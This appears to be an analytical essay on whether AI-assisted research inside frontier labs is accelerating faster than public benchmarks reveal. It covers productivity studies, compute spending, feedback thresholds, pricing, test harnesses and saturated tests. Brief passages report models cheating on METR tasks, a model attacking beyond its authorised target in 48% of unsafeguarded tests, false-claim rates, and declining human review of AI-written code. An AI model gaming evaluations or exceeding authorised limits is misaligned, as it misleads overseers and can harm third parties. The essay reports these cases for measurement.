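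So the developers did produce more, but they also worked more. Their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside office hours rose from 7% to 11%. The study estimates 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes at April 2026 levels of AI use. The researchers had no records of the bugs, so they couldn't tell whether the additional fixes dealt with old defects or with new ones in AI-written code. Lines of code grew faster than pull requests, to roughly 2.2 times the earlier amount, and somebody may have to read every line.

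A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), examines whether more code leads to more finished software. It combines the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with records of their AI use. The study matched developers and compared their activity before and after they adopted a tool. Commits, the individual changes that a developer saves, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the developer types. The cumulative rise was 140% with agents that the developer guides step by step and 180% with agents that work on their own.

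The increase in finished software was much smaller. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, projects rose by 50% and releases, the versions that developers publish, rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app stores, but no rise in total use.

They attribute the loss to human bottlenecks. From the data, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. It is 0 if the two work only in fixed proportions and 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function. At 0.25, with both inputs counting equally at first, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same. Kwa infers an elasticity of at least 0.5 between coding and other work at Anthropic. The two values are for different pairs of inputs, but Demirer's result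 makes it more plausible that much of Anthropic's additional code adds little.

Not every step in this chain has a counterpart in AI research. App downloads depend on how much time people have for apps, so many good new apps could appear without increasing total use. Demand doesn't affect a model's score on a mathematics test. The gap between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases is the better comparison, because an AI developer also has to review, combine and test many small changes before they go into a product.

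### More experiments and more failures

When programming takes less work, a company also runs less promising experiments. Suppose a team can test 10 ideas a month. It picks the most promising, and 3 of them work. With agents it can test 40, but the additional 30 are ideas it would previously have rejected, and only 3 of those work. The team now runs four times as many experiments but has only twice as many useful findings, and its failures have risen from 7 to 34. Companies seldom publish failed experiments, so outsiders see few of these failures. An internal count of experiments includes them all, which is one reason to be careful with figures such as OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher.

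Ideas that work in a small test can still fail in a large model. Anthropic describes a project in which agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the performance gap each method closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But their result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The project would count as a great success in a tally of research results, even though the company's next model would have gained little from it.

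Experiments already take most of the compute that AI developers use for research and development. Epoch AI estimated, mainly from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors, that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. Epoch put the total cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025 at only about $500 million. For GPT-4.5, the largest of these models, it multiplied the likely number of processors by the length of the run and the rental price.

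*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, March 2026) added estimates for two Chinese developers that had just published accounts for their stock market listings. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The three companies differ greatly in size, so final runs probably take a minority of this spending at other developers too, though all the estimates are rough and the OpenAI figure predates the recent rise of agents.

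If nine tenths of this compute goes to something other than final runs, researchers whose agents have the next experiment ready within the hour could easily end up waiting for processors. The agents also need processors. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share was probably still small, but any compute the agents use is unavailable for experiments.

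However, Epoch's split doesn't prove that the gains are lost. The remaining nine tenths includes failed experiments, the production of artificial training data and basic research, but also models that a company trained and never released. It could therefore contain a lot of waste or a strong unreleased model.

### Whether faster research can sustain itself

So far we have treated the uplift as a fixed number, but each better model could raise it. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this feedback would have to be to produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps getting faster even if the company adds no people or compute.

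They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

- The return to research effort, meaning how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to the effort that goes into it. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the value is about 1.
- The response of research effort to better models. Nobody has measured this directly.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. On the ECI scale the value is about 6.5.

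The unknown quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that is one index point better has to make the company's research more than about 15% more productive.

To see how close developers are, they compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If the uplift since then is fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added 9%, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. At 15% a point, the uplift would be more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very probably too high. With Kwa's figure of 2.5 times, the rate would be only 6% a point.

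This supports the idea that the feedback has been too weak to cause runaway progress, but it doesn't show that research has failed to speed up. Below the threshold, better agents can still raise the pace of progress for a time, and growing compute can keep it high. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and most of the rise came late. According to Kwa, code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the response is probably increasing.

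Their first quantity suggests that gains can also be absorbed as easy improvements run out and later ones take more work. A value of 1 means that research effort had to triple every year just to keep efficiency tripling. Some of the uplift from agents may therefore have kept the index rising in a straight line when it would otherwise have started to flatten. The steady rise of 14 points a year would then hide a real benefit, but that benefit would not have given developers a secret lead.

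The paper also explains why a large gain in one place can have little effect overall. Suppose training consists of two processes, and agents can improve only one. As that process gets cheaper, it accounts for less of the total cost, and the other limits further savings, as in Amdahl's law. Some processes also have a ceiling. A program that already uses half of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as fast. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model, and its average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic says this should not be read as a speedup of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

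### Whether the bottlenecks will last

One objection to this view is that companies can see their bottlenecks and have good reason to remove them. When human review began to hold up its engineers, Anthropic had Claude read every proposed change as well. In a retrospective test, this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. It would have missed the rest, but it reduces the load on human reviewers.

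A company can also review less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by another person. The median rate was 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, though the gap disappears after adjusting for how much each contributor submits. The rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% among contributors the study calls fleet operators, who apparently run many agents at once. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of changes. Less review lets code through faster, but researchers can lose time later to errors that slip into an experiment.

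Judgement about what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive path and asked various models for the next step. Another model, given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. This selection favoured the models because the researchers had chosen poorly in every case. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time. People evidently still contribute a great deal to these decisions, though the improvement within five months suggests that they may contribute less in future.

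Compute is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. It also reports that the company has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Kwa calculates that tripling compute every year raises the effective input to research by about 1.6 times a year, even if labour stays the same. But compute was already growing quickly when the index rose by 14 points a year, and that growth helped produce the trend. For the index to rise above that trend, compute would have to grow faster than before, or researchers would have to get more out of each experiment.

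Failed trials may still help improve a model, because researchers can learn from them. A team that has ruled out 34 ideas won't try them in a large run, where a mistake wastes far more compute, and it can use patterns in the failures to decide what to try instead. This works only if a person or an agent takes in the results. Anthropic reports that its employees now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, which suggests that a good part of what could be learned from the additional trials is going unused for now.

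Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper on feedback, reviewed the possible bottlenecks in a note for METR (2026) and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A steady index is weak evidence against such an acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that feedback can become strong enough to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without such feedback.

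The absorption view explains a steady public index well, but it fits the internal data that became available later less well. If the exponent on labour is 0.4 and compute stayed on its old path, staff would have to work about five times as fast to produce the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, they would have to work about 3.2 times as fast. Both figures are above Kwa's estimate from the summer. Either the uplift had grown considerably by the autumn, or something other than faster staff, such as more compute, contributed much of the acceleration.

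## The view that the gains take forms benchmarks do not score

Faster research can also affect released models while barely changing the top public score. A developer may use what it learns to make a model cheaper, faster or safer instead of more capable, or it may sell a version that does less than the underlying model. The model may also be more capable, but the tests too easy to show the difference.

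The ECI is calculated only from benchmark scores, so it does not measure price, speed or safety. In the default version of the trend in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a model adds a data point to the frontier only if it scores higher than every earlier release, so a model that matches the record at a tenth of the price is not added.

### Similar capability at a lower price

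Developers charge for their models by the token, which is often a short word or part of a longer one. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available. It costs $10 per million tokens the model reads and $50 per million tokens it writes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Three weeks later the company released Claude Opus 5.5 for $4 and $20. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the new model matches Fable 5.1 "on most work". If so, a customer who switched would pay 60% less per token for about the same ability.

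Anthropic also claims that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5. This comparison is separate from the one with Fable 5.1, though at least one headline combined them as Fable-level performance at a 40% lower price. Franzen (2026) explains in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the price per token fell by only 20%, and the rest of the saving comes from the model using fewer tokens per task. A task with only ordinary input and output would need about 25% fewer tokens to cost 40% less, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. But token use may have fallen by less than that, because Anthropic also cut the price of cached input, text that the model has already processed, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* notes that cached input makes up most of the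 cost of agent and programming work.

Customers can also set the model's effort, meaning how much it reasons before it answers. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) notes that the 40% saving applies at the default setting and that the new model costs more at maximum effort. But developers tend to publish scores from whichever setting does best. So when a model seems to match a more expensive one at a lower price, the score and the price may come from different settings.

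OpenAI made a similar offer soon afterwards. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes a model that "nearly matches" GPT-6 Astra in programming, computer use and professional work. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's $10 and $50, and its cached input costs a tenth of Astra's. An agent rereads the same files and instructions at every step, so much of its input is cached and its bill can fall by more than four fifths. The table uses invented quantities to compare the cost of a long task at the two models' list prices.

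| | Tokens | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 10 million | $10 | $1 |
| New input | 0.5 million | $5 | $1 |
| Output | 0.1 million | $5 | $1 |
| Total | | $20 | $3 |

Sol comes closer to Astra on some kinds of work than on others. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that Sol equals Astra on DeepSWE, a programming test, at roughly a fifth of the cost. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Sol comes within 2.1 percentage points of Astra at about a seventh of the cost per task. Astra still leads on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, with 68.1%, but it costs $23.80 per task, compared with $5.47 for Sol.

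The pattern isn't new. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* had already presented that model as close to Fable 5 at half the price.

All these price figures come from the companies that sell the models, and they do not show that AI-assisted research caused the savings. A company can lower a price because its costs have fallen, or because it will accept a smaller profit to take customers from a rival. Better processors and distillation from a larger model also make models cheaper to run. Algorithmic efficiency was already roughly tripling each year before agents did much of the research, so some improvement in efficiency was likely without them.

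The 60% fall in three weeks also does not give a rate of progress, because Fable and Opus are different tiers that Anthropic sells side by side and probably develops at the same time. Measuring a rate requires comparing models within a tier, as Anthropic does with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Even then, the saving is hard to convert into index points, because Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points concerns the compute for training a model, not the price of using it.

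Opus 5.5 is also an imperfect example of a gain that benchmarks miss, because Anthropic used only part of the gain to lower the price. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*, the company says the new model beat Fable 5.1 on tests of programming, office work and computer use. On GDPval-AA, which covers work in 44 occupations, Opus 5.5 scored 1,846 and Fable 5.1 scored 1,735. An index that includes such tests can measure that part of the improvement.

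### Speed, reliability and safety

Two models can get the same benchmark score even if one solves the problems much faster. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes an early test in which Opus 5.5 checked and repaired a 200,000-line program in under three hours, while Opus 5 needed more than 20 hours and 2.5 times as many tokens. A benchmark that scored only the finished program would give both models the same score if both programs worked. This was a single customer's test, and Anthropic had reason to publicise such a favourable result.

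Some of the speed comes from the software around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes a task in simulations, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reworked Codex to operate a computer faster, and the new model and software together finished the tasks in another test 1.9 times as fast. An engineer who uses agents to improve Codex in this way helps every customer, but the improvement does not raise the model's ECI score. The same is true of much of the work on the systems that train and serve models, such as the 800 fixes by Claude that reduced errors in Anthropic's service.

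A small gain in per-step reliability can greatly increase an agent's success rate on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error in 36% of cases (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). At 99% per step, it succeeds in 82% of cases. The improvement is four percentage points on a benchmark of single steps, but it more than doubles the share of 20-step tasks that the agent can complete for a customer without an error. A benchmark of long tasks would show the difference if it included enough of them.

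The ranking of models by METR's time horizons can depend heavily on the success rate required. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, nearly twice the 6.4 hours of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. At an 80% success rate the order reverses, with about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 90 for Gemini. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that Gemini may not be more reliable, but the 50% horizon alone would not have shown that it might be.

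Developers also put research into making models behave better. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the target it was authorised to attack in 48% of cases, and Astra never did. On another test, the rate of false claims fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 with a filter that checks a programming agent's actions before the agent carries them out, and a measure that makes the model harder for rivals to copy. These tests and descriptions are the companies' own. Such work takes time that researchers and agents could have spent on capability, and OpenAI reports that its safety work has grown, as a later section describes.

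### Released versions that do less than the underlying model

Safeguards can also lower the benchmark scores outsiders measure. OpenAI tested Astra without production safeguards on ExploitBench, where a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers get a version that helps review code and repair flaws but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a program that proves a flaw can be exploited. If an outsider ran ExploitBench on that version, the refusals would presumably lower the score to far below 100%.

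OpenAI also released Astra in stages and, in practice, in several versions. A limited set of organisations got access on the first day, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow over the next few days. OpenAI plans to offer defenders a version with looser restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. It warns that its automatic safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

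Anthropic releases some versions under separate names. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Mythos 5.1. With Opus 5.5, it routes some requests to other models. The Free Press Journal reports that Opus 5.5 is comparable to Mythos 5.1 in biology and cybersecurity, and that Anthropic therefore applied the same protections as for Fable 5.1. Most cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8, an older model, and some biology requests go to Opus 5. Anyone testing Opus 5.5's hacking skills through an ordinary account will therefore mostly be testing Opus 4.8.

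This kind of substitution affects other tests too. When OpenAI compared models on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Fable 5.1 refused some questions and OpenAI used Opus 5's answers instead. Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%, below the 60.9% of its predecessor, Fable 5. Opus 5 scored 56.4% on its own, so the substituted answers may explain part of the drop. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Willison quotes, lists its result for Fable 5.1 as "max with fallback".

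Safeguards probably have little effect on a broad index. According to Epoch AI, its index and the other measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Refusing to write attack software does little to scores in those subjects. OpenAI also published the results Astra achieved with safeguards off, so this gain was public. Restrictions could hide an acceleration only if they kept getting tighter or covered more subjects. There is some sign of tightening at Anthropic, which launched Opus 5 with fairly relaxed cybersecurity restrictions and Opus 5.5 with strict ones.

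### Tests that have become too easy

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. On the corrected version of Tier 4, OpenAI reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for Astra, a gain of 14.6 percentage points. On the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, a further advance in capability of the same size would add only 2.1 points, taking the score to about 99.7%. Tier 4 has only a few dozen problems, so 2.1 points is about one problem.

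As a test ages, models' scores can bunch near the top and hide large differences in capability. On GPQA Diamond, an older test of very hard science questions, all six models in OpenAI's comparison score between 92.6% and 96.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is less than a point behind Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models complete long tasks by typing commands into a computer, Gemini scores 19.1% and Astra 57.9%.

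Averaging over many tests helps little if most of them are close to saturation. In an invented example, three models, each ten capability points better than the one before, take ten tests. Nine are older tests with a difficulty of 135, and one is a new test with a difficulty of 160. The ECI's formula, with a slope of 0.2 for every test, gives the following scores.

| | Model A (140) | Model B (150) | Model C (160) |
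|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine older tests | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| The new test | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| Average of all ten | 66% | 87% | 94% |

The average rises by 21 points from A to B but only about 7 from B to C, although the two steps are equally large and the score on the new test has quadrupled. On a plot of the average, progress would appear to have slowed to a third of its former speed.

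The ECI avoids this mistake by accounting for each test's difficulty instead of averaging the scores. The rise from 12% to 50% on the new test and the rise from 95% to 99% on the older ones both correspond to ten capability points. Epoch AI used the same kind of statistical model to build a separate mathematics index from the answers to individual questions, so that a hard question can distinguish strong AI models even if the rest of its test is too easy.

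This works only if the models have taken tests that are still hard for them. Suppose models B and C had taken only the nine older tests. Near the top of the curve, one more correct answer in every 250 raises a score from 99.3% to 99.7%. The index counts that as a gain of more than four capability points, which is over three months of progress at the current rate. The index would then depend on lucky guesses and typing errors, or on how strongly Epoch's method pulls extreme estimates back towards the middle.

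Mistakes in a test make this worse. The curve assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, but if 3% of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model will get only about 97%. Multiple-choice tests have the opposite problem, because a model that knows nothing can still guess. For an index based on the programming test WeirdML V2, Epoch corrected for both:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum score − guessing rate)

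On a test with a guessing rate of 25% and a realistic maximum of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50% when rescaled to the range between them. This correction requires knowing the maximum, which is hard to establish until models are close to it.

A new, difficult test restores some precision, but at first only a few recent models have results on it, so Epoch has to estimate its difficulty from those. Epoch also says that too few tests covered a long enough series of models, which limited its study, and that it would like more tests outside programming and mathematics.

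A composite score can stay the same even when the best models are far from its maximum. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points less than Fable 5.1. But OpenAI reports that Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, up from Sol's 22.4%, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, up from 18.1%. Those skills may have little weight in the Intelligence Index. OpenAI may also have chosen to show the tests on which Astra had improved most. On LifeSciBench, for example, Astra gained only 0.4 points.

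### Tests that are too short

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but the range it can measure depends on how long METR's tasks are. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. Metavert puts the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17.4 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. METR said only "at least 16 hours" and called this the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

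With only five tasks in the longest group, one more success raises the success rate on that group by 20 percentage points. A model with a true horizon of 64 hours would succeed on most of them, but METR would have little basis for distinguishing it from a model with a horizon of 30 hours. If the frontier horizon keeps doubling about every 129 days, it would go from 16 hours to 64 in about eight and a half months. Progress could be much faster or slower, and METR could still report the same result from these tasks.

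This also makes it hard to measure the capability gap between public and internal models. In its review of February and March 2026, METR put the public frontier at a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and judged that companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. The gap could be a few hours or several doublings.

While a shortage of long tasks can hide progress, undetected cheating exaggerates it. METR could not give a reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The figure is about 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. In METR's earlier review, at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

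### One model, two scores

The harness, the software around a model during a test, can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so a model must explore each game, work out the goal and plan its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the day OpenAI launched it.

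The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The model can write notes and carry them from one move to the next, but it has to select what to keep. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses the session when it grows too long for the model's working memory, so the model doesn't have to work out the same things again.

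Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness, depending on its reasoning effort setting. In the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. The best run also cost less in the Provider Adapter, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. For the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

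OpenAI had found the same effect earlier with a weaker model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once the harness kept the model's reasoning and compressed long sessions. The model itself was no more capable, but a customer who used these settings would have noticed a large difference.

A common harness can therefore hide a gain, since it leaves out improvements that a company makes in the software around its model. Comparing scores from different harnesses can also produce a false gain. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a comparison made in many reports, including its own, between Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which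 is still a very large gain. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies and now plans to report both results with clear labels.

### What the public can still measure

All these gains are real, and most are visible to outsiders. Developers publish their prices, and ARC Prize lists the cost of each run beside the score. If companies had mainly used faster research to make models cheaper, the price of reaching a given score should be falling faster than it did before agents became common, which outsiders can check using public data. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol show that prices fell in the autumn of 2026, but not that they fell faster than before.

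Cost savings also tend to raise benchmark scores, unless the test is saturated. When each token costs less, a developer can let a model reason for longer at the same price, and longer reasoning usually improves results. OpenAI's comparison should reflect this improvement because it uses each model's best score at any effort setting.

Test makers respond to saturation too, though with a delay. OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench using software flaws from the preceding three months, partly because models might have learned about older ones in training. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, which leaves room for much higher scores. ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

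Models made very large gains on several of the newer tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 10.3% for Sonnet 5, at the same price per token. Such gains make it hard to argue that benchmarks in general could not register developers' progress. But a steep rise on a new test doesn't prove that progress has accelerated. On a test with a slope of 0.2, an ordinary year's gain of 14 index points lifts the score from 20% to 80%. The same gain would have barely changed the score a few years earlier, when models were scoring close to zero.

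The ECI has also shown an acceleration before. Epoch AI compared several possible curves for four measures of progress and found strong evidence that three of the measures, including the ECI, sped up from 2024 onwards. The speedup coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The exception was WeirdML V2, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

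A change in pace of that size in programming or mathematics should therefore show up in the index again, as long as enough tests are still hard for the best models. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is also based on benchmarks, though some of the company's internal tests were close to saturation. Gains in price, speed and safety can explain why customers benefit more than the top score suggests, but they can't explain an acceleration that shows up in benchmarks inside a company but not in the public index.

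## The view that public results already show nearly everything

The fourth explanation is that there is no large hidden acceleration. Developers have better models in private, but customers get them within months, so outsiders see the same progress slightly later.

### Why developers would struggle to hide much

The main reason for this view is competition. In Epoch AI's table, 13 models set a new public record on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average. The longest gap between records was 104 days. Leads were also small. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic's best public model and OpenAI's were less than a point apart, or about three weeks of progress. A company that released nothing for six months would fall about 7 points behind, slightly further than xAI's Grok 4.6 trailed Claude Fable 5 in August.

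A company that falls behind also loses money. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. By his count, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. That revenue helps pay for compute, so a developer that stopped selling its best model would have less to spend on training the next one. Few of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to release research-capable models, but the companies have kept releasing strong models since then.

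Companies and their staff also talk about their progress. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof eleven days after it began training the model responsible. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people with inside information had long been "shouting from the rooftops" about what it meant. Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its technical document for Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR published its findings on the company, so anyone who read the document had a rough idea of the speedup's size. But such claims only help outsiders who can tell which ones to believe. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

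Outsiders might be able to detect faster research inside a developer from the market for processors, even if its staff kept quiet. If agents could do a researcher's work, companies would bid for more processors to run them on. Todd estimates that an H100, a common AI processor that rents for about $2 an hour, can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5. The price of compute had been falling by around 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote in spring 2026. Ordinary customers running programming agents could also have caused this rise, so outsiders can't tell from the price alone what is happening inside a company.

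### The public trend

In an analysis of scores since December 2021, Epoch AI found that the best public score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. Its September 2026 update groups the models by type instead of splitting them at a date. Reasoning models have advanced by 14 points a year since the first appeared in September 2024, while the best models without reasoning advanced by 6. If that slower trend had continued, the best model of June 2026 would have scored about 144, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

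All 13 records since September 2024 are within 2.2 points of a straight line, and the most recent, Fable 5, is half a point above it. No model released after Fable 5 had beaten it by mid-August, so the public frontier was then about 2 points below the line.

The 2024 acceleration is well established, largely because of how Epoch AI tested for it in its April 2026 study. A flexible enough curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch judged each curve by how well it predicted models that had not been used to fit it. Epoch compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which becomes infinitely steep at a finite date.

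For the ECI, the test began with the models released up to June 2024. Epoch fitted each curve to those models alone and compared its predictions with the scores of the models that came out in the next six months. It then added the next model to the data, fitted the curves again and repeated the comparison until the data ran out. The error for each round was

error = √(average of (predicted score − actual score)²)

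Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Epoch chose the curve with the lowest average error, then left out observations, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether the choice depended on a few models. It also ran the test on data that rose gradually between releases instead of jumping at each one, because otherwise a company could appear to progress faster just by releasing more often.

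Three of Epoch's four measures had sped up (the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and the mathematics index). A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, described these three best, which would mean that progress jumped once and then continued at a steady, higher pace. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the scores about as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise rate of growth. The data in April 2026 therefore showed that progress had sped up, but not whether it was still speeding up.

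The finding also may not apply to all kinds of work. A computer can check most answers in mathematics and programming, so developers can train models on huge numbers of these problems by rewarding correct answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### Naam on the level and rate of automation

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI: models make researchers more productive, and strong models train smaller ones. He expects that AI systems will eventually improve themselves without people, but he doubts there will be a runaway process in which each generation builds a better successor faster than the last one did.

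A runaway process requires more than a rising level of automation, such as agents doing a quarter of a company's research one year and half the next. The rate at which models improve would also have to keep climbing, and an index that gains 14 points every year shows no sign of that. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on the economics blog Noahpinion, summarizes Naam's case and lists "no sign yet of an acceleration in the rate of AI progress" among his four main arguments. Two others concern diminishing returns: each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before, and further progress takes ever more compute and money.

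Naam also argues that agents can do only short pieces of research alone. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, models succeeded without human help 86% of the time when the task would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Naam estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score that it should succeed at the same rate on tasks of about four hours, which is 16 times as long. He concludes that public benchmarks make models look more useful for research than they are. If so, outsiders are more likely to overestimate what happens inside OpenAI than to underestimate it.

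The comparison is rougher than the factor of 16 suggests, as Naam partly concedes. OpenAI's figure excludes tasks in which a person stepped in, but a researcher may step in just because it is quicker than letting the agent find its own mistake. An agent that needs one correction in four hours can still save the researcher most of a day.

Naam also estimates that the feedback from better models to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be only about 2 to 3 times stronger. But even feedback too weak to sustain itself can speed up research for a while. If developers had doubled their pace and then held it there, Naam would be right that there was no explosion, but outsiders could still have missed a large change. He adds that he could be wrong and that "we need better data".

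### Todd on Claude Mythos

Todd took the possibility of an acceleration more seriously. He tried to explain why Claude Mythos Preview had jumped ahead on Anthropic's index but not on Epoch's. He suspected that the two indexes tested different skills, but one of his footnotes points to a simpler explanation. Epoch had not scored Mythos, so outsiders had converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale and arrived at about 161, which was probably slightly too high. Both readings therefore came from the same test results, but Mythos was compared with different models. It was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models, but not far ahead of the best models in the industry.

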